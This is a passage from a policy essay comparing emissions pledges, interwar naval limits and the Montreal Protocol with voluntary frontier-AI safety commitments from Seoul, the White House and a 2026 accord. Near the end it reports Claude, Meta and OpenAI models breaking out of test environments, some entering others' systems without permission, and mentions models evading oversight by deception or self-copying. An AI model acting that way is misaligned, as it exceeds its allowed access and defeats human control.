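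A global emissions cut can be divided fairly among countries in many ways, for instance by population, wealth or past emissions. The Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL compared countries' pledges with the resulting shares in *The new NDCs for 2035* (2026). Only five pledges matched any of the shares that would hold warming to 1.5°C, but almost all matched at least one of the shares that would probably hold it below 2°C. Together, the pledges still fall well short of a 2°C path, because each country's pledge can match the formula that gives it the smallest cut. Kyoto's negotiators had to agree on one set of shares, which is partly why the negotiation was so hard.

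The next conference was held in Antalya in November 2026. A draft decision that the UNFCCC circulated on 16 November would have requested parties to revisit and strengthen their NDCs before the second stocktake, but the conference did not adopt it, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the campaign group Third World Network, blame the EU, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. They also report that the parties again failed to agree on guidance about the features an NDC should have. Paris therefore still has no common counting rule like the one in New START, which counted every bomber as one warhead, and one country can promise a cut from a past year's emissions while another promises a cut per unit of economic output.

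### The United States leaves twice

Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but the three-year rule kept him from giving notice until November 2019. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country became a member again thirty days later, on 19 February 2021. No other country had to consent. Congress didn't have to either, because the United States had joined by executive agreement. Slaughter had pointed out that such an agreement does not necessarily bind the next administration.

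Biden pledged in April 2021 to cut emissions to 50–52 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030, and in December 2024 to reach 61–66 per cent below it by 2035. Trump began the second withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The IEA now treats both pledges as abandoned.

The notice period had very little effect in either case. A ceiling would have bound the United States for another year, but under Paris the American government could drop the policies behind its target at once and was obliged only to file and report during that year.

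The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that the American reversal will add about 0.1°C to warming by 2100, according to Borenstein (2026), in *UN projections say world is losing ground*. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) explains that UNEP used the group's 2025 calculation, which removed the American targets from the projection and found 0.06–0.07°C. The calculation leaves out any effect on other governments. Johan Rockström, who directs the Potsdam climate institute, told Borenstein that the true effect is probably larger because other countries reduce their efforts too.

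The evidence on that is mixed. At least 39 more parties filed pledges during 2026, after the American notice and mostly after the exit, so the withdrawal did not stop the process. But Climate Action Tracker lists Canada and New Zealand beside the United States among governments rolling back climate action, and neither had to leave the agreement to do it. The American change is already visible in US emissions, which rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, because electricity demand grew and coal power recovered.

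### Projected warming

UNEP makes two estimates of warming by 2100, one assuming that countries carry out their pledges and one assuming that they only continue current policies. Its three latest reports gave these figures.

| Emissions Gap Report | If countries keep their pledges | On current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

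The ranges arise because poorer countries make some of their pledges conditional on foreign money. A third of the large drop in 2025 came from a change in how UNEP calculates rather than from the ratchet, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. Inger Andersen, UNEP's director, said the new plans "barely move the needle" (Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, covered the report). PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) compares the 2025 figures with those from 2024.

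Projected warming under national pledges rose again in 2026. Borenstein puts the increase at about 0.1°C, which implies that the 2.6°C figure should be compared with the top of the 2025 range. The comparable figure for 2024 would then be 2.8°C, so projected warming fell by about 0.2°C over a complete round of pledges, and half of that came from changes in method. UNEP attributes the latest rise to the American withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions. Pledges filed since the 2025 report made a negligible difference, according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026). If countries also met all their net-zero targets, promises to stop adding greenhouse gases on balance by some later date, warming would reach 2.1°C, still above the Paris goal.

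Carrying out the new NDCs would put emissions 11–15 per cent below their 2025 level by 2035. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of UNEP's summary, gives the cut needed as 24 per cent to stay below 2°C and 45 per cent to get back to 1.5°C by 2100. The UNFCCC's estimate looks worse, at 6 per cent below 2019 levels by 2035, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. In November 2025 the UNFCCC had expected 12 per cent, but that figure still included the United States, and its analysts had to guess at the pledges of the many countries that had not yet filed.

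UNEP has also had to change the path it measures the gap against. Until 2025 it used one that kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. UNEP now considers it unavoidable that the world will pass 1.5°C by more than a tenth of a degree, so the 2026 report uses the path with the lowest overshoot still possible, in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and then falls as people remove some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes a year against the new path and would have been 25 billion against the old one, so 9 billion tonnes of the apparent narrowing from earlier reports comes from the change of definition.

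### How much of the improvement Paris caused

Projections of warming were higher before the agreement. Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* gives the figure from the time of Paris as 3–3.5°C, while the UNFCCC draft from Antalya starts from "more than 4°C according to some projections" and ends at 2.6°C. Comparing 3–3.5°C with the current-policy figure of 2.8°C gives an improvement of 0.2 to 0.7°C. The draft's comparison gives at least 1.4°C because it starts from the highest forecasts and ends with a figure that assumes every government fulfils its pledge.

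UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in lowering the projections and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Before Paris, forecasters expected global emissions to rise by 20 to 48 per cent by 2035, as GreentechLead's *UNFCCC report shows global emissions could fall 12% by 2035* reported. Emissions have grown by only 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, less than half the earlier rate. At the old rate, emissions in 2025 would have been about 64 billion tonnes instead of 58.4 billion. Over the decade 63 countries cut their emissions, although 124 others increased theirs by four times as much in total. UNEP finds good evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and the agreement gives governments a recurring date by which they must produce such policies, or at least plans for them. The UNFCCC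 also found that the new NDCs had taken up conclusions from the first stocktake, which is the most direct sign that the review step changes what countries write.

Sceptics can accept all of those numbers without crediting Paris. Wind and solar power have outpaced the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, and much of the fall in their cost came from German subsidies and Chinese factory-building that began years before the agreement. An emissions forecast from 2015 that underestimated solar power would have been too high with or without a treaty. Evidence that policies work also does not show that Paris prompted them. The EU's cap on emissions, for instance, dates from the Kyoto years. Rogelj's observation also counts against the pledges, because a target weaker than the existing trend cannot be driving that trend.

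Whatever improvement there was in projected warming came mostly in the first years after Paris, before the ratchet had run a full cycle, so it is hard to credit to the ratchet. Climate Action Tracker judges that climate action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years". Its estimate of warming under current policies was 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024 and is now 2.7°C, and its estimate under the 2030 and 2035 targets did not change in the latest round. This pattern would fit an agreement that changed expectations once, when nearly every government signed it, and has had little additional effect since. It would also be expected if cheap solar power caused most of the improvement.

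Researchers have tested pledge-and-review in laboratory games that volunteers play for money, but they cannot observe the past decade without the Paris Agreement. Comparing that decade with the Kyoto years does not help much, because emissions grew faster then largely due to China's industrial boom, and China had no Kyoto target. China's growth has since slowed and it has filed national pledges (NDCs) under Paris, but its emissions growth would have slowed anyway as its economy matured.

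## Revising a ceiling: the naval treaties and the Montreal Protocol

New START's warhead limit stayed at 1,550 for as long as the treaty was in force, and Kyoto's second set of targets took legal effect on the day they expired. Governments have revised some other binding ceilings in time for the changes to matter. The naval treaties between the world wars and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer both set firm numerical limits, and countries and companies soon turned to whatever those limits did not cover. The naval limits expired in 1936 and a new arms race followed, while the ozone limits are still in force and are far stricter than the ones governments first signed.

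### Battleship limits and the move to cruisers

On 6 February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop competing in capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried the heaviest guns. The text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), set a maximum total tonnage for each navy's capital ships, in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan and 1.67 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns of more than 16 inches. The three largest navies had to scrap every capital ship that was not on an agreed list, including those under construction. With a few exceptions, no navy could start a replacement until November 1931.

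Japan accepted a limit of three-fifths of the American tonnage partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong.

The counting rule measured a ship armed, crewed and ready for sea but without fuel, so a navy that needed long range did not have to give up guns or armour to carry more fuel. Each government told the others the dimensions of its new ships. No inspectors checked the figures, and some governments understated them. Italy declared its Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, but they were more than 1,000 tons heavier.

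For smaller warships, the treaty limited size but not number. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns of more than 8 inches. All five navies began building cruisers at or close to the maximum size, so the limit became the standard design. Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to cap the total but failed. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific.

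They succeeded in London on 22 April 1930. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, set totals for every major type of warship that the Washington treaty had left open. It also allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers (with guns of more than 6.1 inches), Britain 15 and Japan 12. The Americans planned to have 15 of theirs by 1935, totalling 150,000 tons, an average of 10,000 per ship.

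| Maximum tonnage | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | None | None |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | None | None |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | None | None |
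| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | None | None |

Navies found new gaps. Heavy cruisers were now scarce, so Japan and the United States built light cruisers almost as large, with fifteen smaller guns each. Japan designed its ships to take 8-inch guns later, and fitted them in 1939. The London treaty also exempted ships of 600 tons or less, so Japan built torpedo boats just under that size and loaded them with so many weapons that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934. The negotiators did close one gap in time. The Washington treaty had counted only aircraft carriers above 10,000 tons, and Japan was building one of about 8,000 tons when the London treaty began counting carriers of any size.

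France and Italy stayed out of the new limits because Italy insisted on equality with France and France refused it. Britain therefore faced a cap on its own cruisers while two neighbouring navies had none. The negotiators added an escalator clause to deal with this. If a country outside the limits built ships that a member considered a threat, the member could raise its own limit without the others' consent by telling them how much it needed and why. The others could then raise theirs in proportion. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

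The clause let the treaty adapt quickly, but only by loosening its limits. It also preserved the ratios between members, which were what Japan objected to.

### Japan's notice of 1934

Many Japanese naval officers and nationalists found the ratios humiliating. The London terms gave Japan about 70 per cent of the American tonnage in the newly limited types, better than the 60 per cent for capital ships. An ultranationalist still shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, in November 1930, partly over the treaty.

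The parties could change the Washington treaty only by mutual agreement. They had expected technology to make changes necessary, so the treaty required a conference on "technical and scientific developments" after eight years, but any changes made there would also have needed unanimity. A party that wanted different numbers and could not persuade the other four could only give two years' notice, which would end the treaty for everyone. The treaty would run until at least 31 December 1936 and continue indefinitely if nobody gave notice.

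On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty, two days before the deadline for ending it in 1936. In the accompanying message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito asked for "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Japan had invited the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would. The US secretary of state, Hull (1934), replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*. He accepted that any nation could decline to renew a treaty, but argued that countries with different defensive needs could not have both equal navies and equal security. He offered to negotiate during the two years that remained.

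Japan withdrew from a new London conference in January 1936, and the United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty on 25 March. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows that this treaty did not limit total tonnage. It limited the size of individual ships and required each party to notify the others at least four months before starting work on a new ship. It also lowered the maximum gun size for battleships to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 if any signatory of the Washington treaty refused to accept the change by April 1937. Japan refused, so the United States switched its new battleships to 16-inch guns, while Britain, which had already ordered its guns, kept to 14.

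Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the Washington treaty expired. Japan began the *Yamato* that November, with 18-inch guns and a displacement of more than 60,000 tons. Japan would not tell the other powers what it was building, so in 1938 the three remaining parties used another escalator clause to raise their limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

The ceiling on battleships held while it was in force, and it saved all five governments a great deal of money. It failed because the parties stopped agreeing on the ratios. A better procedure for changing the numbers would probably not have helped, because Japan would have lost a majority vote and left anyway.

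### One group of chemicals under the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. On 16 September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to limit CFCs, and the protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, according to PacLII's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

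The Montreal Protocol set each country's limit as a percentage of its own output and use in 1986. It counted output and use by multiplying the quantity of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much ozone a tonne of it destroys, and adding up the results. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* originally required countries to freeze the five main CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989 and halve them by 1998. The parties revised this schedule in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* (1990) and again in its *Annex I* (1992).

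| Limit on the main CFCs in developed countries (% of 1986 level) | Agreed in 1987 | Revised in 1990 | Revised in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July 1989 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| From July 1993 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| From July 1998 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| From 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The 1990 revision loosened the schedule at one point, dropping the 20 per cent cut due in 1993, in exchange for halving the chemicals three and a half years sooner and then eliminating them. The parties also promised to meet in 1992 to try to speed up the schedule, and did so. The final version agreed at Copenhagen allowed exceptions only for uses the parties jointly agreed were essential.

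The protocol's adjustment clause let them move this fast. A proposal to change the numbers must reach all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they may decide by a two-thirds majority. The new numbers need no ratification by parliaments and bind every party, including those that voted against them, normally six months after official notice. Under the 1987 rules, the majority also had to represent at least half of the world's consumption, so the largest users could together block a change. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990) replaced that condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties.

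In practice the parties have made every adjustment by consensus, so nobody knows whether an outvoted country would comply. The possibility of a vote still gave reluctant governments a reason to settle.

The Montreal Protocol adjustments of 29 June 1990 came into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Those of November 1992 took effect in September 1993. The only amendment to the Kyoto Protocol's targets needed ratification and took eight years to come into force. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have used the adjustment clause at seven of their meetings, most recently the thirtieth, in 2018, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*.

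### Assessments, substitutes and gaps

Scientific assessments give the parties to the Montreal Protocol a reason to revisit its limits. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6* requires a review at least every four years, based on reports from expert panels. One panel covers the state of the ozone layer, another the effects of its loss on health and nature, and a third possible replacements for the controlled chemicals. The third panel's members may not take instructions from governments or companies, and the panel presents information without recommending policy, according to the Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*. In 1992, reports that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected persuaded governments to move the end date for CFCs from 2000 to 1996, according to India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*.

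The adjustment clause covers only chemicals already on the protocol's list. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. This limit mattered because industry replaced CFCs with other gases, much as navies replaced battleships with cruisers. Many manufacturers first switched to HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do. The parties anticipated this and in 1990 listed HCFCs as "transitional substances" that countries could use freely but had to report. Two years later they capped them.

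The next replacements, HFCs, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the parties agreed to reduce them. World output and use peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their initial targets, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Since 1990 the Montreal Protocol has not counted chemicals that factories use up entirely in making other chemicals, because little was expected to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that enough does escape that the ozone layer's recovery could be delayed by up to a decade, towards the 2070s, and also lists space debris among the causes.

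Air sampling can detect production that governments do not report, and it has exposed one large hidden breach of the Montreal Protocol. Emissions of CFC-11 rose after 2012, although production should already have stopped everywhere. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

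Overall the protocol has worked, and every country has ratified it. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Antarctic hole still varies from year to year, and in 2026 it was the largest in a decade, although the long-term recovery remained on course (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

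### Why countries joined and stayed

The Montreal Protocol included trade measures against non-members from the start, whereas Kyoto gave its members no way to put pressure on the United States when it stayed out. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators. They also had to discourage exports of the related technology. A non-member could avoid these measures only by showing that it met the limits anyway, so it gained very little by staying out.

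From 1993, the 1990 amendment banned all exports of the chemicals to countries outside the protocol. It also treated any country that had not accepted the limits on a particular chemical as an outsider for that chemical. This offset much of the weakness of amendments, since a government that refused to ratify one risked losing its trade in the chemicals it covered. A party may leave the protocol after a few years by giving a year's notice, but it would then face the same bans, and none has left.

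The Montreal Protocol also gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals ten more years to meet each limit, and a Multilateral Fund pays the extra cost of switching. The parties approved another $695 million for the fund in November 2026, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

### What AI training has in common with CFCs

The limits on CFCs were easier to agree on because fewer than two dozen companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Frontier AI training is at least as concentrated. Finke puts China, in second place, around seven months behind the United States, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most frontier training today. However, the number of companies able to reach any fixed FLOP figure will grow as chips improve, and nothing similar happened with CFC production.

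Chemical companies also had a substitute to sell, because people wanted cold food and another gas could provide it. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and went on to sell the replacements. AI has no such substitute, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones that customers pay for. Companies could still sell smaller or more specialised models, but Finke expects a broad limit to mean giving up real benefits. The closest equivalent to a new coolant would be a way to make very capable models safe.

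Developers can compensate for a cap on FLOP with better algorithms and data. The Montreal panels could assign every gas an ozone-depleting potential that stayed roughly constant, but no fixed figure converts FLOP into danger.

Members of an AI agreement would have some trade leverage, because few companies can make the most advanced AI chips and members could refuse to sell them to outsiders. That would put strong pressure on most countries but less on China, which already faces American restrictions on chip sales and is building its own industry in response. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures worked partly because the largest producers of CFCs were members from the beginning. If either the United States or China stayed out of an AI agreement, the members would have little to threaten it with.

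Montreal's procedure would also be slow for AI. A change takes about a year, with six months' notice of the proposal and six more before it takes effect, unless the parties decide to bring it into force sooner. Proposals for a compute cap therefore ask for more frequent reviews. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, compared with two years in the Washington treaty, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken four months. Members would then have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

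The condition of the Montreal Protocol that is hardest to reproduce is that no government wanted CFCs for an advantage over its rivals. The ozone layer protected every country, and giving up the chemicals did not make a country weaker. Japan in 1934 cared about how its navy compared with the American one, and no ceiling could have satisfied both countries. Washington and Beijing similarly care about their relative positions in AI, although both would also lose if a dangerous model escaped control, wherever it was developed.

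## The Seoul commitments and the company pledges that followed

No treaty limits the training of AI models. Governments have asked companies for pledges instead. The most detailed are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea.

The 16 companies came from four regions, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

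### What the companies promised

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company made five main promises.

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. The company should explain how it chose them, give examples, and take advice from "trusted actors" such as its home government.
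3. Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and if no safeguard can achieve that, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".
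5. Publish all this in a safety framework before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The companies also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments. They could withhold details if disclosing them would increase risk or expose commercial secrets, and the harm would be out of proportion to the benefit, but they should still share those details with governments "as appropriate".

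The fourth promise comes closest to a ceiling, because it requires a company to stop at a certain point. But the company decides where that point is, tests the model, judges whether its own safeguards work and estimates the remaining risk. It can define a threshold by the model's capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or how customers will use the model. Two companies could therefore put the same model on opposite sides of their thresholds while both keep the promise. The text requires that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not assign that assessment to anyone outside the company.

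The commitments apply only to frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This definition moves with the technology, so it does not go out of date as a FLOP figure does. However, a company slightly behind the leaders can argue that it has no frontier models, even if its latest one would have been the best in the world a year earlier.

### The same steps under the Paris Agreement

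The AI summit in Paris opened on 10 February 2025, which by coincidence was also the day countries' new targets under the Paris climate agreement were due.

| | Paris Agreement | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the pledge? | Each country | Each company |
| What must it contain? | A climate target of any size | Thresholds, safeguards and a plan for what happens at a threshold |
| When is it due? | Every five years | Once, by February 2025 |
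| What do the parties report? | Emissions and progress, every two years | How they carry out the commitments, with no set dates or format |
| Who can question a report? | Experts and other governments | Nobody has a right to |
| Is there a common review? | A global stocktake every five years | No |
| May a new pledge be weaker? | Each "will represent a progression" | Yes, if the company publishes its reasons |
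| What if a party files nothing? | A committee can open a case | No procedure |

The Seoul commitments set more requirements for a pledge than the Paris Agreement does. A country can satisfy the Paris Agreement with any target, but a company that signed the Seoul commitments has to state risk thresholds, justify them and describe what it will do on reaching one. It also has to promise not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below those thresholds. The Paris Agreement requires no comparable promise.

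But there is almost no follow-up once the companies have published their frameworks. The UN climate secretariat keeps a register of national climate pledges, counts them and estimates their combined effect, and nobody does this for the Seoul commitments. Britain's AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research centre, held a conference in San Francisco in November 2024 where companies could discuss their drafts, but the commitments don't require anyone to compare the finished frameworks. The politicians who had collected the promises also soon lost power. Rishi Sunak's government fell in July 2024, and South Korea's parliament suspended President Yoon Suk Yeol that December.

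A stocktake for AI would have to work differently from the climate one. Tonnes of carbon dioxide add up, so a strong pledge from one country partly makes up for a weak one from another. If one developer releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, other developers' strict thresholds do not make up for it. In a useful review, reviewers would therefore look for the weakest framework and ask its developer to explain it.

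The Seoul commitments also lack a ratchet, a rule against weakening earlier pledges. The companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", and the companies pledge to publish any changes and the reasons for them. A company whose new model is about to reach a threshold could raise the threshold, post an explanation and remain in full compliance. The Paris Agreement's ratchet is weak, but it gives critics a standard to cite.

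The companies had a respectable reason for wanting this freedom, because nobody in 2024 knew how to measure most of these risks and some of the first thresholds were bound to be wrong. A company that could never loosen a threshold would also have an incentive to set it loosely at the start. The text could still have required an outsider to approve any change that weakened a framework, but it does not. Companies have revised their frameworks often. *Published company policies*, kept by METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023.

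### The governments' own thresholds

The day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union made a parallel promise to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including the point at which a model's abilities could pose "severe risks" unless those risks were reduced. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives two examples: a model that gives meaningful help to a non-state group trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. China took part in the talks but did not sign.

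Shared thresholds would have filled the largest gap in the company pledges by letting each company compare its own thresholds with a common set. The ministers aimed to write proposals with companies, academics and civil society and have them ready for discussion before the Paris AI summit.

The Paris summit produced no thresholds. Its closing statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI, dealt mostly with access, energy use and jobs, and Britain and the United States refused to sign it. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, signed by more than 200 prominent people, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibited uses and behaviours. Ministers in Seoul had taken on much of that task in May 2024.

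Each company had promised a specific deliverable by a set date, and its name would be missing from a short public list if it failed. The ministers promised only to develop proposals, and no single government would be embarrassed if none appeared.

### Who published a framework

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

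| First published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Between the two summits | Magic, Naver |
| Around the Paris AI summit, early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

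Ten of the original 16 companies are among the 12. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. Neither document is a plan for managing severe risks from frontier models.

The deadline prompted some companies to act. Seven frameworks appeared within a few weeks of it, and most of the companies that wrote them had shown no sign of doing so before Seoul. This is stronger evidence that a pledge changed behaviour than most of the evidence for the Paris Agreement. Some of the documents were hurried. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a finished version within three months, but did not publish it until August.

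Companies stopped filing policies after the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies with published policies, and the tracker's count was still 12 in December 2025. Countries kept filing climate pledges long after their deadline, probably because their ministers have to face one another at a conference every year. Companies that missed the Seoul deadline had no comparable meeting to attend afterward.

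All three Chinese signatories are among the companies that published nothing. The British government had presented Zhipu's signature as evidence that the commitments included companies from both leading AI powers, but the frameworks came mainly from American companies. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, never signed. Mistral, the leading French developer, published nothing for the Paris summit. Inflection also published nothing, but this matters less because Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months before Inflection signed.

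### How outsiders rated the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the French non-profit SaferAI, graded all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for managing risk. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices found across the frameworks would score 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18. A revised version from March 2026 lowers the 54 per cent figure to 51.

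The researchers' main complaint was that the frameworks were vague. A reader could rarely predict from one what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. When the companies signed in Seoul, Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether each company was doing enough. SaferAI's evidence suggests that the frameworks are poorly suited to this.

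SaferAI took its scoring criteria from risk management in older industries, which is a stricter standard than the Seoul text, so a company could do everything it promised in Seoul and still score badly. The researchers also graded documents, and a company may be more careful in practice than its documents require. But outsiders cannot hold a company to unwritten practices, and the company can drop them without telling anyone.

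In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and Zhipu got an F.

### The White House pledges of 2023

Some of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had made earlier ones. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16, though not the same 16 that signed in Seoul.

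The companies promised to:

- have insiders and outsiders attack their models to look for dangerous faults, a practice called red-teaming;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- encourage outsiders to report flaws;
- help people recognise audio and images made by AI;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- research the risks to society;
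- use AI on major problems such as disease and climate change.

The pledges came with no thresholds, no deadline and no procedure for checking whether anyone kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using each company's public disclosures. The average score was about 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent.

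Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Secrecy explains some but not all of this. The researchers could give credit only for what companies had made public, and a company that is careful about security may say little about it. But a company can describe the standard it follows or hire an auditor without helping attackers. Two years after the promise, outsiders could not tell whether most of these companies had kept it.

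Protecting model weights is among the most important of the eight promises, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to reports summarised in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested the idea to Trump at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted the text. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

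The agreement followed a series of incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which their models went outside the test environment. All three companies had published safety frameworks by then, but the Seoul commitments did not require anyone to investigate whether the companies had followed their frameworks.

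Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that the companies accepted:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
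3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

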